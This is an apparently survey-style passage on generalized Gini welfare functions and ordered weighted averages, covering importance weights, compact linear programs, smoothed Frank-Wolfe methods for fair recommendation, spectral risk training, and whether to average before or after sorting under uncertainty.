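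All these methods assume that a GGF describes the person's preferences. Reimann, Schumacher and Vetschera (2017), in *How well does the OWA operator represent real preferences?*, tested this with people who ranked options described by several attributes. The ordered average fitted their rankings slightly less well than a weighted sum did, and people whose rankings suited the weighted sum were also more consistent. However, most people did not let a gain on one attribute fully make up for a loss on another. One plausible reading is that people care about balance and also about which attributes score well, and the GGF captures only the balance.

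### Objectives of unequal importance

Doubling the punctuality scores before sorting backfires for a council that cares twice as much about punctuality. With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, timetable C, with scores of (4, 7, 8), ties with its mirror image (8, 7, 4). Doubling punctuality, the first score, turns them into (8, 7, 8) and (16, 7, 4), and the less punctual timetable wins by 52/7 to 46/7. The larger numbers make punctuality look well served, so it moves to ranks with less weight.

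Doubling the punctuality shortfall works better. Measured from 10, the shortfalls are (6, 3, 2) for C and (2, 3, 6) for its mirror image, with punctuality first. Doubling the first entry of each gives costs of 8 and 5, so the more punctual timetable ranks higher. However, this changes the definition of balance, because the punctuality shortfall should now be half as large as the others. *Multi-objective Bandits* also cites a weighted version of ordered weighted regret from 2013.

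Alternatively, the scores can stay unchanged and the important components can count more than once. Operations researchers call this the weighted ordered weighted average. *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions* (Yu, Siddique and Weng, 2023) uses it for services such as data centres, where some customers pay for better treatment. In the paper's example, three users have importance weights of 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the rank weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. This is equivalent to a list of six people, with four copies of the first user and one of each of the others. Each rank weight is split evenly between two positions in the list, so the six positions have weights of 3/12, 3/12, 2/12, 2/12, 1/12 and 1/12.

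If the users' benefits are (10, 5, 15), the sorted list is 5, 10, 10, 10, 10, 15, and the weighted total is 110/12, or about 9.17. When the importance weights don't translate into a few whole copies, the method interpolates linearly between the running totals of the rank weights. The paper's formula sorts from worst to best, but the running totals it prints are for a list sorted from best to worst. Its results are still correct.

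Anonymity now holds only among users of equal importance. Swapping the second and third users' benefits leaves the total at 9.17, but swapping the first and second users' benefits reduces it to 6.25. The transfer principle weakens in the same way. Moving one unit from the first user to the second, who is worse off, gives (9, 6, 15) and lowers the total to 8.75, because the loss counts four times and the gain only once. Yu and colleagues accept this for paying customers, and argue that fairness requires equal treatment only of users with equal rights. This is harder to accept for villages, unless the importance weights represent their populations, in which case each copy is a person and anonymity still holds among people.

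Importance weights break anonymity, which is often the reason for using them when combining criteria. The objectives still need a common scale because the method sorts their scores, so expressing one objective in percent can reverse the ranking.

### How much the weights matter

When there are only a few options, we can calculate which weights favour each one. If every set of non-increasing weights that sum to 1 is equally likely, timetable C is best for 53% of them, B for 29% and A for 18%. Council members could therefore disagree a good deal about the weights and still agree on C, but a member who cares strongly about the total or the worst score would have reason to object.

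One of Bourdache and Perny's examples leaves even more room for disagreement about the weights. Three people share a selection from seven items, and the main candidates give them benefits of (70, 61, 37), (71, 50, 45) and (55, 49, 48). The first candidate has the highest total and the last has the highest minimum. After two answers from the simulated planner, (71, 50, 45) was certain to be best. But with the first rank weight set to 1, the second weight could still have been anything from about 0.18 to 0.80, and the third weight anything from about 0.14 to 0.80.

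Baak and colleagues similarly found that when the true weights were fairly close to maximin, about 20% of randomly drawn sets of weights explained four observed decisions perfectly. But they also constructed a case in which small differences mattered. A decision-maker used weights of (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) for one choice and (0.54, 0.33, 0.13) for another. Their main method estimated (0.46, 0.29, 0.25), which is close to both sets of weights but reproduces neither choice. Pure maximin is much further from both sets but reproduces one of the choices. Approximate weights therefore don't guarantee a good choice when several options are nearly tied.

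There is less evidence from machine learning. The main experiments in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* use only the halving weights, so they cannot show whether a gentler set would change the behaviour. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* trains one system for many sets of weights and tests it on the otters and abalone with three new ones: (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). Its methods produced more balanced populations than a system trained on weighted sums. But the paper's definition of the GGF requires the larger weight to come first, so the first and third sets are identical. The second is the plain mean, so the test covers only one steep set of weights and one flat set.

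## Computing the best option, with ranking as the large-scale case

Once a council has fixed its scale and rank weights, it can find the best of three timetables with a few lines of arithmetic. Scoring every option is impossible when dividing a budget, which can be done in infinitely many ways, and impractical when ranking films for thousands of viewers. An optimizer has to search these options without scoring every one, and sorting the scores makes the search harder than it is for a plain sum.

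### Kinks and concavity

Most optimizers use rates of change to set each step. The GGF's rates of change jump wherever two scores tie, and the best option often lies exactly at a tie. In the earlier example, two villages share a fund of 10, and a unit of benefit costs 1 in the first village and 1.5 in the second. With rank weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the best division gives each village a benefit of 4. Moving one unit of money from the first village to the second lowers the GGF by 0.44, and moving it the other way lowers it by 0.11. An algorithm that searches for a point where the rate of change is zero will not find one.

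Concavity makes up for this by keeping the search from getting stuck at a second-best answer. The GGF is the smallest of the weighted sums that the reordered weights produce, so maximizing it means finding the largest number that exceeds none of those sums. If the scores depend linearly on the decisions, this is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. But the program has one constraint for each reordering, which means millions for ten objectives.

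### A linear program of manageable size

Ogryczak and Śliwiński (2003), in *On solving linear programs with the ordered weighted averaging objective*, derive a much smaller program from the cumulated sums. It rests on a formula for the sum of the k worst scores that involves no sorting:

sum of the k worst scores = maximum over r of (k·r − total shortfall of the scores below r).

For timetable C, with scores of 4, 7 and 8, and k = 2, the formula works as follows.

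| r | 2r | Shortfalls below r | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | none | 8 |
| 7 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 + 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 | 6 + 3 + 2 | 9 |

The maximum is 11, the sum of the two worst scores. Raising r by a small amount increases k·r by k times that amount and increases the total shortfall by that amount for every score below r. The difference therefore rises while fewer than k scores lie below r and falls once more than k do. At the peak, r lies between the k-th worst score and the next. The total shortfall is then k·r minus the sum of the k worst scores, so subtracting it from k·r leaves that sum.

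The GGF adds up the cumulated sums, each weighted by the drop from one rank weight to the next. Write δₖ for the drop wₖ − wₖ₊₁, with δₙ = wₙ, and yᵢ for the score on objective i. The program is then to maximize

δ₁(r₁ − D₁) + δ₂(2r₂ − D₂) + … + δₙ(nrₙ − Dₙ),

where Dₖ is the sum of n shortfalls d₁ₖ, …, dₙₖ, and each dᵢₖ must be at least rₖ − yᵢ and at least 0. The solver chooses the option, the thresholds and the shortfalls all at once. It has no reason to make a shortfall larger than necessary, since shortfalls only reduce the total. In the village example both drops are 1/3. Setting both thresholds to 4 leaves no shortfalls at the division (4, 4), and the total is (4 + 8)/3 = 4, which is the GGF.

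If the original problem has q decision variables and p constraints, the new one has n² + 2n + q variables and n² + n + p constraints, apart from the requirement that some variables be non-negative. That adds 120 variables and 110 constraints for ten objectives, and about 10,000 of each for a hundred. (The paper's short version of the formula prints the shortfall with its sign reversed, but the program itself is correct.)

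Many sets of rank weights allow an even smaller program. If the weights drop at only one rank before the last, as when a planner combines the mean of the worst-off fifth with the overall mean, the program needs one threshold and n shortfalls, because the sum of all the scores needs no threshold. Ogryczak and Tamir (2003) use the same method to minimize the sum of the k largest costs, with n + 1 extra variables. They show that, for a fixed number of decision variables, the solution time grows only in proportion to the number of costs and constraints.

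The program works only if the weights never increase. If a drop from one weight to the next were negative, the solver could raise the total by choosing a bad threshold or overstating the shortfalls. Handling such weights requires binary variables to record which scores are among the k worst, which makes the problem far harder.

Ogryczak and Śliwiński tested their programs on random portfolio problems. Each problem was to divide money among securities, and the objectives were the returns in equally likely scenarios. The table gives average solution times in seconds on a 200 MHz Pentium, with a limit of 500 seconds. The dual is an equivalent program in which variables and constraints swap roles.

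| Scenarios | Securities | One constraint per reordering | Compact program | Its dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.60 | 69.35 | 8.80 |
| 60 | 100 | 20.15 | 113.95 | 44.95 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.10 | over 500 | 54.60 |
| 100 | 100 | 60.80 | over 500 | 278.80 |

Surprisingly, the program with a constraint for every reordering was often the fastest. The solver added constraints only as needed. It started with a few reorderings, solved the problem, sorted the resulting scores to find the reordering that mattered most, added it and repeated. But this method was less reliable. With 100 scenarios and 200 securities, it ran out of time or had numerical problems on 12 of the 20 test problems. The compact program was slower, but its times varied little from one problem to the next.

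Chassein and Goerigk study other compact programs in *Alternative Formulations for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Objective*. One saves variables by treating the matching of weights to scores as an assignment problem. Its dual needs only 2n extra variables (200 for a hundred objectives), though it still needs n² constraints.

### Options that cannot be mixed

A council can spend any fraction of a fund on a village, but some decisions, such as whether to build a bridge, must be whole numbers. The formula for the cumulated sums still holds, since it applies to any list of scores, so the same program works once the solver restricts the decisions to whole numbers. The thresholds and shortfalls can stay continuous. The restriction may make the program take longer to solve, even in problems where maximizing a plain sum would give whole numbers without it.

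In the earlier example with options (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the GGF with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 picks (4, 4). If a solver is allowed to mix fractions of options, a weighted sum is unaffected, because at least one whole option always scores as well as the best mixture. Under the GGF, however, the solver returns half of (10, 0) and half of (0, 10), which gives (5, 5). That isn't one of the options, and rounding the mixture to either of its two parts gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) instead of (4, 4).

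Finding the shortest path on a map has the same difficulty. With one traveller, a linear program is guaranteed to return a complete path, even if its variables aren't restricted to whole numbers. That guarantee is lost when the cost version of the GGF is applied to the travel times of several travellers. *End-to-End Learning for Fair Multiobjective Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto, 2024) considers three species that must cross a map of 12 by 12 tiles together but move at different speeds on land, water and rock. The paper trains a neural network to predict a single cost for each tile, so that an ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds a route with a good GGF value. The network was trained on at most 100 maps and beat networks trained on the plain sum or on the tile costs themselves. The method cannot guarantee the best route, because there may not be a single set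 of tile costs that produces it.

*Equity by Design?* (2026) addresses the same problem in recommendation, where each item is either on a user's list or not. Its criterion for users is the average outcome of the worst-off groups, which is a GGF with zero weight on the other groups. Solving the program exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper also covers two other methods, rounding the solution of the linear program and following gradients. At the sizes tested, both scale better than the exact solver and keep most of the fairness.

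The usual stepwise method for leximin can fail when the options are discrete. After maximizing the worst score, it finds an objective that cannot rise above that level, sets it aside and continues with the others, but there may be no such objective. For example, if the options are (4, 6) and (7, 4), both have a worst score of 4, but each objective exceeds 4 in one of them. Ogryczak and Śliwiński instead maximize the worst score, then the sum of the worst two with the worst score held at its maximum, and so on. In the example, the second step correctly picks (7, 4), whose sum is 11, over (4, 6), whose sum is 10.

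### The subgradient

With thousands of objectives, even n² constraints are too many. An algorithm can instead start from some option and improve it in small steps. To choose the direction of each step, it sorts the objectives by their current values and gives each one the weight for its rank. For timetable C, the weights are 4/7 for punctuality, 2/7 for cheapness and 1/7 for comfort.

This list of weights is a subgradient: changing the scores cannot raise the GGF by more than the sum of the changes, each multiplied by its weight. The list defines one of the weighted sums that the GGF never exceeds. If two scores tie, either order gives a valid subgradient, and so does any mixture of the two. Methods that learn the scores by trial and error start from the same rule. Pardeshi and colleagues also use the fact that the weights always add up to the same total.

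The algorithm calculates a decision's overall effect by multiplying the decision's effect on each score by that score's weight and adding the results. If the villages have benefits of 1 and 6, another unit of money is worth 2/3 in the first village and 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 in the second, so money should move to the first.

Even at the best division, (4, 4), the algorithm shifts money towards whichever village happens to come first in the sorted list. Either shift makes the division worse, so the algorithm has to shorten its steps over time, which makes it slow. If a step breaks a constraint, such as the size of the fund, the algorithm must also return to the nearest permitted option, and for some problems this correction takes more computation than everything else.

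### Users and items as two populations

Ranking on a large platform has all these difficulties. Do and Usunier consider a service that shows each of n users a short list chosen from m items, such as films or songs. The service estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each user would like each item. Users are less likely to look at lower positions. In the experiments, the chance of looking at position k is 1/log₂(1 + k), which is 1 for the top position, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third.

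A user's utility is the sum of the values of the items on the list, each multiplied by the chance that the user looks at it. An item's exposure is the sum of those chances over all users. Exposure matters because artists and sellers depend on it, so both lists of scores stand for people's interests. The objective is

(1 − λ) × GGF of user utilities + λ × GGF of item exposures,

where λ is between 0 and 1. It sorts users only against users and items only against items, so the two kinds of score do not need a common scale for sorting. Someone still has to choose λ, which decides how much user utility the service gives up for more equal exposure.

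The service may choose lists at random. Suppose it shows one film to each of two users, and both value film X at 1 and film Y at 0.8.

| Recommendation | User utilities | Exposure of X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| X to both users | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| X to one user, Y to the other | 1, 0.8 | 1, 1 |
| X or Y to each user by coin toss | 0.9, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

With rank weights of 1 and 1/2 on both sides, the user GGFs are 1.5, 1.3 and 1.35, and the item GGFs are 1, 1.5 and 1.5. The coin toss is the best of the three if λ is above 3/13 (about 0.23), and showing X to everyone is best below that. The figures for the coin toss are averages, so the toss counts as equal treatment even when one user ends up with the worse film.

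Randomization also makes the problem tractable. Utilities and exposures are linear in the probabilities, and any mixture of two ranking policies is another ranking policy. The problem is therefore to maximize a concave function over a convex set, which avoids the combinatorial search that fixed lists would need.

### Which rankings the function can reach

Do and Usunier judge policies by Lorenz efficiency. A policy is Lorenz-efficient if no other policy has cumulated sums that are all at least as high, for both users and items, with at least one higher. In the table, giving X to one user and Y to the other is not Lorenz-efficient, because the coin toss raises the worst-off user's utility from 0.8 to 0.9 and leaves total utility and both exposures unchanged.

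If both sets of rank weights strictly decrease and λ is strictly between 0 and 1, every policy that maximizes the objective is Lorenz-efficient. Conversely, every Lorenz-efficient policy maximizes the objective for some choice of λ and the two sets of rank weights. The proof applies the standard theorem about weighted sums over convex problems to the n + m cumulative sums of users and items.

The converse needs randomization. Suppose two people have only three possible outcomes, (4, 4), (0, 10) and (2, 6.5), and the planner cannot mix them. The cumulated sums are (4, 8), (0, 10) and (2, 8.5), so no outcome dominates another. But no GGF ranks (2, 6.5) first, because mixing the other two with equal probability would give average cumulated sums of (2, 9), which beat (2, 8.5).

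Even when a policy is optimal for the chosen weights, a solver may return a different one that ties with it. The result still distinguishes the GGF from the main alternative, which sums a concave function of each utility, such as a logarithm or a power. Varying one exponent for users, another for items and the balance between them cannot in general produce every Lorenz-efficient policy. The GGF can, because it has a separate weight for every rank, though that is far more weights than anyone will set by hand.

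### Smoothing the corners

With n users and m items, a linear program for this objective needs on the order of n × m² variables, one for each combination of user, item and position. For 15,000 users and 15,000 items, that is more than three trillion variables. Subgradient methods are no more practical, because after each step the algorithm would have to find the nearest set of valid probabilities.

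The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, published in 1956, avoids that correction. At each step it replaces the objective with a linear approximation, finds the best policy under that approximation, and moves the current policy part of the way towards it. The result is valid because it is a mixture of valid policies. For rankings, finding the best policy at each step only requires sorting each user's items.

The algorithm can stall, though, if it uses subgradients as the approximation. Suppose a planner can choose any mixture of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), with rank weights of 2/3 for the lower score and 1/3 for the higher. The best choice is (6, 6), with a GGF of 6. At each step, the algorithm gives weight 2/3 to whichever score is currently lower. Under those weights, the option with 10 on that score is worth 20/3, while (6, 6) is worth only 6. If the algorithm starts at (10, 0) or (0, 10), it therefore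 keeps switching between those two options, never selects (6, 6), and approaches (5, 5), which has a GGF of 5.

Do and Usunier solve this by rounding off the corners. They replace the GGF with its Moreau envelope, which for a score vector y is

maximum over z of [GGF(z) − (squared distance from y to z)/(2β)].

The envelope at y is the largest value, over all points z, of the GGF at z minus a penalty for the distance between z and y. It is differentiable everywhere and exceeds the GGF by at most β/2 times the sum of the squared rank weights. A larger β makes the envelope smoother but a less accurate approximation of the GGF.

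For two scores with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the envelope gives the lower score a weight of 1/2 plus the gap between the scores divided by 2β, up to a maximum of 2/3. With β = 3 and a gap of 0.3, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The better extreme then has a weighted sum of 5.5 and (6, 6) has a weighted sum of 6, so the algorithm finally selects (6, 6).

For more scores, the smoothed weights are a point in the permutahedron, the set of all mixtures of the reorderings of the rank weights. With three different weights, this set is a flat hexagon whose corners are the six ways of assigning the weights. The gradient of the envelope is the point of the set closest to −y/β. The set can have n! corners, but the pool adjacent violators method finds the closest point without listing them.

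1. Sort the scores and give each one its usual rank weight.
2. Pool two neighbours if the gap between their scores is smaller than β times the drop between their weights.
3. Give each member of a pool the pool's average weight, plus the pool's mean score minus the member's own score, divided by β.
4. Merge neighbouring pools that still conflict.

For timetable C with β = 8, the gap of 3 between the worst two scores is large enough to keep punctuality's weight at 4/7. The gap of 1 between cheapness and comfort is too small, so the method pools them, and their weights change from 0.286 and 0.143 to 0.277 and 0.152. Sorting takes about n log n steps, and pooling takes about n. Do and Usunier present the use of this projection for the GGF as their main technical contribution, which builds on earlier work on differentiable sorting.

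The whole algorithm starts from each user's favourite items. At step t it computes every utility and exposure, converts them into smoothed weights and gives each item a score for each user:

(1 − λ) × (user's weight) × (item's value to that user) + λ × (item's weight).

An item with little exposure gets a bonus on everyone's list, but the bonus affects badly served users' lists less, because their tastes have more weight. At iteration t, the algorithm ranks each user's highest-scoring items by score and mixes these lists into the policy with probability 2/(t + 2). It also reduces β in proportion to 1/√t, so the envelope approaches the true GGF.

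After T steps, the remaining error is at most a constant divided by √T, so halving this bound takes four times as many steps. For a smooth objective, it would take only twice as many. The final policy is a set of ordinary lists, each with a probability, so the service can draw one directly. Earlier methods had to extract such lists from a table of probabilities. Storing all the lists takes space, since a run of 50,000 steps for 15,000 users generates up to 750 million short lists.

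### The ranking experiments

Do and Usunier tested the method on music, films and friend recommendations.

| Data | Size | Steps for the GGF | Steps for smooth baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm | 2,000 users, 2,500 artists | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| MovieLens | 15,000 users, 15,000 films | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Twitter | 13,000 users | 50,000 | 5,000 |

The music and film experiments used a standard prediction method to fill in missing preferences and treated the results as the truth. One task was to trade total user utility against the Gini coefficient of item exposure, with equal weights for users and item weights that fell in equal steps from 1 to 1/m. The other task replaced total utility with the utility of the worst-off quarter or half of users. Each user in that group had a weight of 1, and each of the rest had a weight of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.

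The first of the three baselines reduces the standard deviation of exposure, which is easier to optimize than the Gini coefficient. The second, FairRec, guarantees every item a minimum exposure and ensures that no user would prefer another user's list, but it could not handle the film data. The third adds up concave functions of utilities and exposures.

The GGF gave the best trade-offs on both tasks and both datasets. Do and Usunier expected this, because both tasks used the GGF as the evaluation measure, while the baselines optimized something else. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the algorithm works at this scale, but they can't show that users or artists would find its rankings fairer. The paper reports the results as curves, without stating the size of the gains. The guarantee of Lorenz efficiency doesn't cover the equal user weights in the first task, because it requires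 strictly decreasing weights.

In the Twitter experiment, users are also the items being recommended. Each user's score combines the value of the recommendations they receive with the value of being recommended to others, so a single GGF is enough. The GGF again gave the best trade-offs between total utility and inequality, and between total utility and the utility of the worst-off quarter, though the standard-deviation baseline came close on inequality.

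A separate test compared smoothing with plain subgradients. On Last.fm, the subgradient version levelled off below the best value, as in the example with (6, 6). On MovieLens, it reached the best value, but more slowly than smoothing with a large initial β. Smoothing adds almost no time per step, since most of the time goes to sorting the users' lists, so there is little reason to leave it out.

The method takes the estimated preferences as given. If the service underestimates how much people would like an unfamiliar artist, the GGF will balance exposure against the wrong utilities. The method also does not account for how users and artists respond to the rankings over time.

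### Training on sorted scores and losses

Training the predictor and the ranking together can reduce the damage from poor estimates. Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto (2024), in *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages*, use Do and Usunier's solver as part of training a search engine. A neural network predicts how relevant each document is to a query, and the solver turns the predictions into a ranking. The objective combines relevance with a GGF of the average exposures of several document groups. The training loss is how far the ranking falls short of the best one under the true relevance scores.

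The best ranking jumps as the predictions change, so the loss has no useful derivative. The method uses a substitute loss that needs only two rankings, one computed from the true relevance scores and one from twice the predicted scores minus the true ones. The difference between the two rankings shows which predictions to raise or lower. During training, 100 solver steps were accurate enough, compared with 500 for the final rankings.

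The researchers trained on 10,000 queries from Microsoft's search data, with 20 to 100 documents each, and on Yahoo data with fewer list lengths. With two groups, the gaps in exposure were far smaller than under methods that only add an unfairness penalty to the loss. The gaps were similar to those of an earlier system that solves a linear program for every query, but the new method was more than ten times faster for long lists. The new method also handled three to seven groups, where the earlier system usually found no solution, although relevance fell further with more groups. It covers only the exposure of documents within each query, so it omits the user side of Do and Usunier's objective.

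In the portfolio experiment from the paper with the three species, Dinh and colleagues compared two ways of smoothing. The task was to predict returns on 50 assets in several scenarios and choose a portfolio with a high GGF across the scenarios. Training through the Moreau envelope worked nearly as well as adding a quadratic term to the linear program, and both beat predicting the returns first and optimizing afterwards. The linear program ran out of memory beyond six scenarios because the version they used has a constraint for every reordering, which means 5,040 of them for seven scenarios. Ogryczak and Śliwiński's compact version would have needed 56 extra constraints.

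Sorting can also be part of the training loss itself, with one component for each training example. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. A spectral risk instead sorts the losses and gives the largest ones the most weight, so it is the version of the GGF for quantities to be minimized. The aim is usually reliability on hard cases rather than fairness, but the optimization problem is the same. It is also harder to train on small batches, as is normally done, because the rank of a loss depends on the whole dataset. For example, if all the weight is on the largest of 100 losses, a random batch of ten contains that loss only one time in ten.

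Recent work has made such training more dependable. *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (2026) shows that sorting the losses and weighting their gradients by rank gives a valid subgradient for the sample, and proves a convergence result as the sample grows. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) adds smoothed sorting, including the projection onto the permutahedron, to JAX and PyTorch.

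*A Semismooth Newton Augmented Lagrangian Method for Sparse Spectral Risk Optimization* (2026) presents a method that is designed to be fast while still optimizing the exact objective. According to the paper, subgradient methods are often too slow for large problems, and smoothing methods typically solve only an approximation. SOREL, a recent method that uses random samples, converges to the exact solution but requires a strongly convex penalty on the model's parameters. The usual penalty for setting many parameters to zero therefore can't be used alone. The new method handles such sparse models without smoothing the spectral risk, and uses a specialized version of pool adjacent violators to handle the points where the risk is not differentiable.

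The problem's difficulty still depends on the direction of the weights. *Ordered Weighted Average Support Vector Regression* (Martínez-Merino, Puerto and Rodríguez-Chía, 2026) fits a regression by sorting its errors and weighting them by rank. If larger errors get at least as much weight as smaller ones, the problem is a continuous quadratic program. Any other order requires yes-or-no variables, and the paper uses faster approximate methods for larger datasets. Limiting the influence of outliers requires giving the largest errors less weight, which leads to the harder problem.

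## Uncertain outcomes: averaging before or after sorting

When chance affects the scores, a planner can apply the GGF in two ways. One is to average each component's score over the possible outcomes, then sort the averages and apply the GGF weights, which gives the welfare of the average. The other is to calculate the GGF of each outcome and then average the results, which gives the average welfare. Economists call the first ex ante, because it is based on people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, and the second ex post.

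Suppose a coin toss decides whether two villages get benefits of (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the rank weights are 2/3 for the worse-off village and 1/3 for the other. The expected benefits are (5, 5), which have a GGF of 5. But each outcome has a GGF of 10/3, so the expected GGF is also 10/3. A certain (4, 4) has a value of 4 under either method. A planner who averages before sorting therefore prefers the toss, while one who sorts first prefers the certain (4, 4).

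### The value of randomizing

The welfare of the average is never lower than the average welfare, because the GGF is concave. With two components and weights that sum to 1, the GGF is the mean score minus (w₁ − w₂)/2 times the gap between the scores. Both methods treat the mean alike, so they differ only in the gap:

welfare of the average − average welfare = (w₁ − w₂)/2 × (average gap − gap between the averages).

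In the toss, the average gap between the villages is 10 and their averages are equal, so the two methods differ by 1/6 × 10 = 5/3. The order of the two steps matters only when chance changes which village is worse off. For example, a toss between (2, 8) and (0, 4) is worth 8/3 under both methods because the first village is worse off in both outcomes. For costs, the inequality is reversed because the cost version is convex.

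Randomizing can't raise the average welfare above the welfare of the best available option, because an average never exceeds the largest value in it. It can raise the welfare of the average outcome above that level, and a planner who averages first would choose the toss even over a guaranteed (4.9, 4.9).

Repetition makes the choice between the two methods less important. If the villages toss the coin every day and their benefits add up, their average daily benefits even out. The expected GGF of these averages is about 4.87 over 100 tosses and about 4.99 over 10,000. Taking turns instead of tossing a coin gives exactly 5. This works only if good days make up for bad ones, which they don't for someone who has to reach a clinic today and will only have an excellent bus service tomorrow.

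### Equal chances or equal results

For a single toss, the planner has to decide whether equal chances have value when the results are unequal. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that they do. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) discusses his example, which compares giving a prize worth 4 to Ann with tossing a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. The average welfare is the same for both policies, since one person gets 4 and the other gets nothing either way. Diamond thought the toss was better, and it also has the higher welfare of the average, at 2 compared with 4/3 for giving the prize to Ann.

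Fleurbaey replies that if a fair chance matters, losing a fair toss is better for Bob than being passed over, and Bob's score should include the difference. The two policies then have different results. The reply is consistent, but the planner still has to work out how much a lost chance was worth.

The main objection to averaging first is that it can favour an option that is certain to turn out worse. Fleurbaey imagines a change in the climate that will either help people near the poles and harm those in the tropics, or do the reverse. Either result is much worse than no change, but if everyone's expected score stays the same, so does the welfare of the average. The villages are a stronger case, because a toss between (11, 0) and (0, 11) has a welfare of the average of 5.5 and so beats a certain (5, 5), even though both of its outcomes have a GGF of only 11/3.

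This violates a principle from Nebel's example, that a policy with a better result in every case is the better policy. Decision theorists call this principle dominance too, although it compares outcomes rather than objectives. Fleurbaey supports it by imagining an adviser who shares the planner's values and knows how the coin will land. The adviser would recommend (5, 5) however it lands, so the planner already knows the advice and can follow it.

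Supporters of averaging first can answer that both villages expect 5.5 from the toss, so a planner who refuses it overrides a unanimous preference. Fleurbaey considers this unanimity weak because it depends on ignorance. One village is certain to lose, and it would object if it knew it was the loser. The planner already knows that the final benefits will be 11 and 0, but not which village will get which.

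That argument doesn't cover a risk that one person takes alone. Suppose Ann can have 2 for certain or toss a coin for 4 or 0, while Bob's score is fixed. If Bob has 2, the average welfare is 2 when Ann takes the certain 2 and 5/3 when she gambles. If Bob has 5, it is 3 either way. Whether Ann's gamble does any harm therefore depends on Bob's score, which is the failure of separability again. Fleurbaey points out that the dead no longer face any risk, so the value of a risk to future generations could depend on how well past ones lived. He proves that ruling this out while keeping dominance leaves essentially only weighted sums of expected scores, which removes the aversion to inequality. Averaging first avoids the problem in this example, because Ann's expected score is 2 whether she gambles or not.

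Fleurbaey also derives the average welfare from axioms. The ranking of uncertain prospects must be continuous and anonymous and satisfy dominance. It must also respect people's expected scores whenever their relative positions are the same in every outcome. The only rankings that meet these conditions are those based on the expected value of a rank-weighted sum, and the transfer principle then puts the weights in descending order. The axiom about expected scores avoids the conflict over the coin toss because it doesn't apply when the villages' positions depend on the coin.

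### Consistency over time

Averaging first can also make a planner change plans for no good reason. Once the coin has landed and the villages are about to get (10, 0), that result is worth 10/3, while another toss is worth 5. A planner who applies the rule again would toss again, and would never accept a result. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal showed in 1992 that the planner can avoid this by taking the past into account, since the losing village has already had its chance. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, accept this as a possible remedy for the inconsistency, but consider the violation of dominance more serious.

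People do reverse such decisions. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) describe a lottery with 20 tickets, one of which wins. Household A already holds the ten red tickets, and someone has to divide the ten blue ones between A and household B. Most people give all ten to B, so that each household has an even chance. If they then learn that the winning ticket is blue, most want to split the blue tickets equally. Carrying out both steps gives A a 75% chance of winning, although the first step was meant to make the chances equal.

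In the laboratory, this reversal was the most common pattern. About 40% of participants strictly preferred to commit in advance, which would make sense for someone who wanted even chances and expected to waver. But those who chose commitment tended to be the least likely to switch, and about 30% of participants preferred to keep their options open. Many of those who had to state a full plan in advance also included the later split. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a simple rule of treating people equally at each step, regardless of the effect on overall chances. The experiment therefore shows that people care about equal chances, but it is poor evidence that they maximize the welfare of the average.

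### Mixing the two values

Some economists want to count both chances and results. *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities* (Gajdos and Maurin, 2004) discusses three policies for two people and two equally likely outcomes. The values in the table use rank weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

| Policy | First outcome | Second outcome | Welfare of the average | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
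| Shared fate | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Equal chances | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Fixed winner | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The welfare of the average is the same for the first two policies, and the average welfare is the same for the last two. Someone who prefers the first policy to the second and the second to the third needs a different rule. Gajdos and Maurin prove that, under a few axioms, a policy's value must lie strictly between its welfare of the average and its average welfare whenever the two differ. The most important axiom requires a policy to rank higher than another if it is at least as good in every outcome and for every person, and better in some outcome or for some person. A weighted average of the two values, of the kind that *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997) considers, meets this condition. With equal weights, the three policies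 get 1/2, 5/12 and 1/3.

Fleurbaey and colleagues object that such mixtures typically have the faults of both methods, as the village example shows. Under the equal mixture, a coin toss between (13, 0) and (0, 13) scores 5.42 and ranks above a certain (5, 5), though each of its outcomes is worth only 4.33. A toss between (11, 0) and (0, 11) scores 4.58 and ranks below (5, 5), though it gives both villages a higher expected score. In *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, Chew and Sagi (2012) instead start from the GGF of the average scores and add a term for how closely people's outcomes move together, which can also express a preference for a shared fate. There is some evidence that people's attitudes fit a rule that counts both chances and results. In an experiment reported in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Feldman and López Vargas, 2023), most participants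 cared about unequal results and also sought equal chances.

Equal chances are much less appealing when the components are criteria rather than people, because criteria have no claim to fair treatment. A council that tosses a coin between a punctual but expensive service and a cheap but unreliable one will still end up with a service that is poor on one criterion. For criteria, averaging before sorting makes sense mainly when the decision is repeated and the scores accumulate.

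### Bandits with several costs

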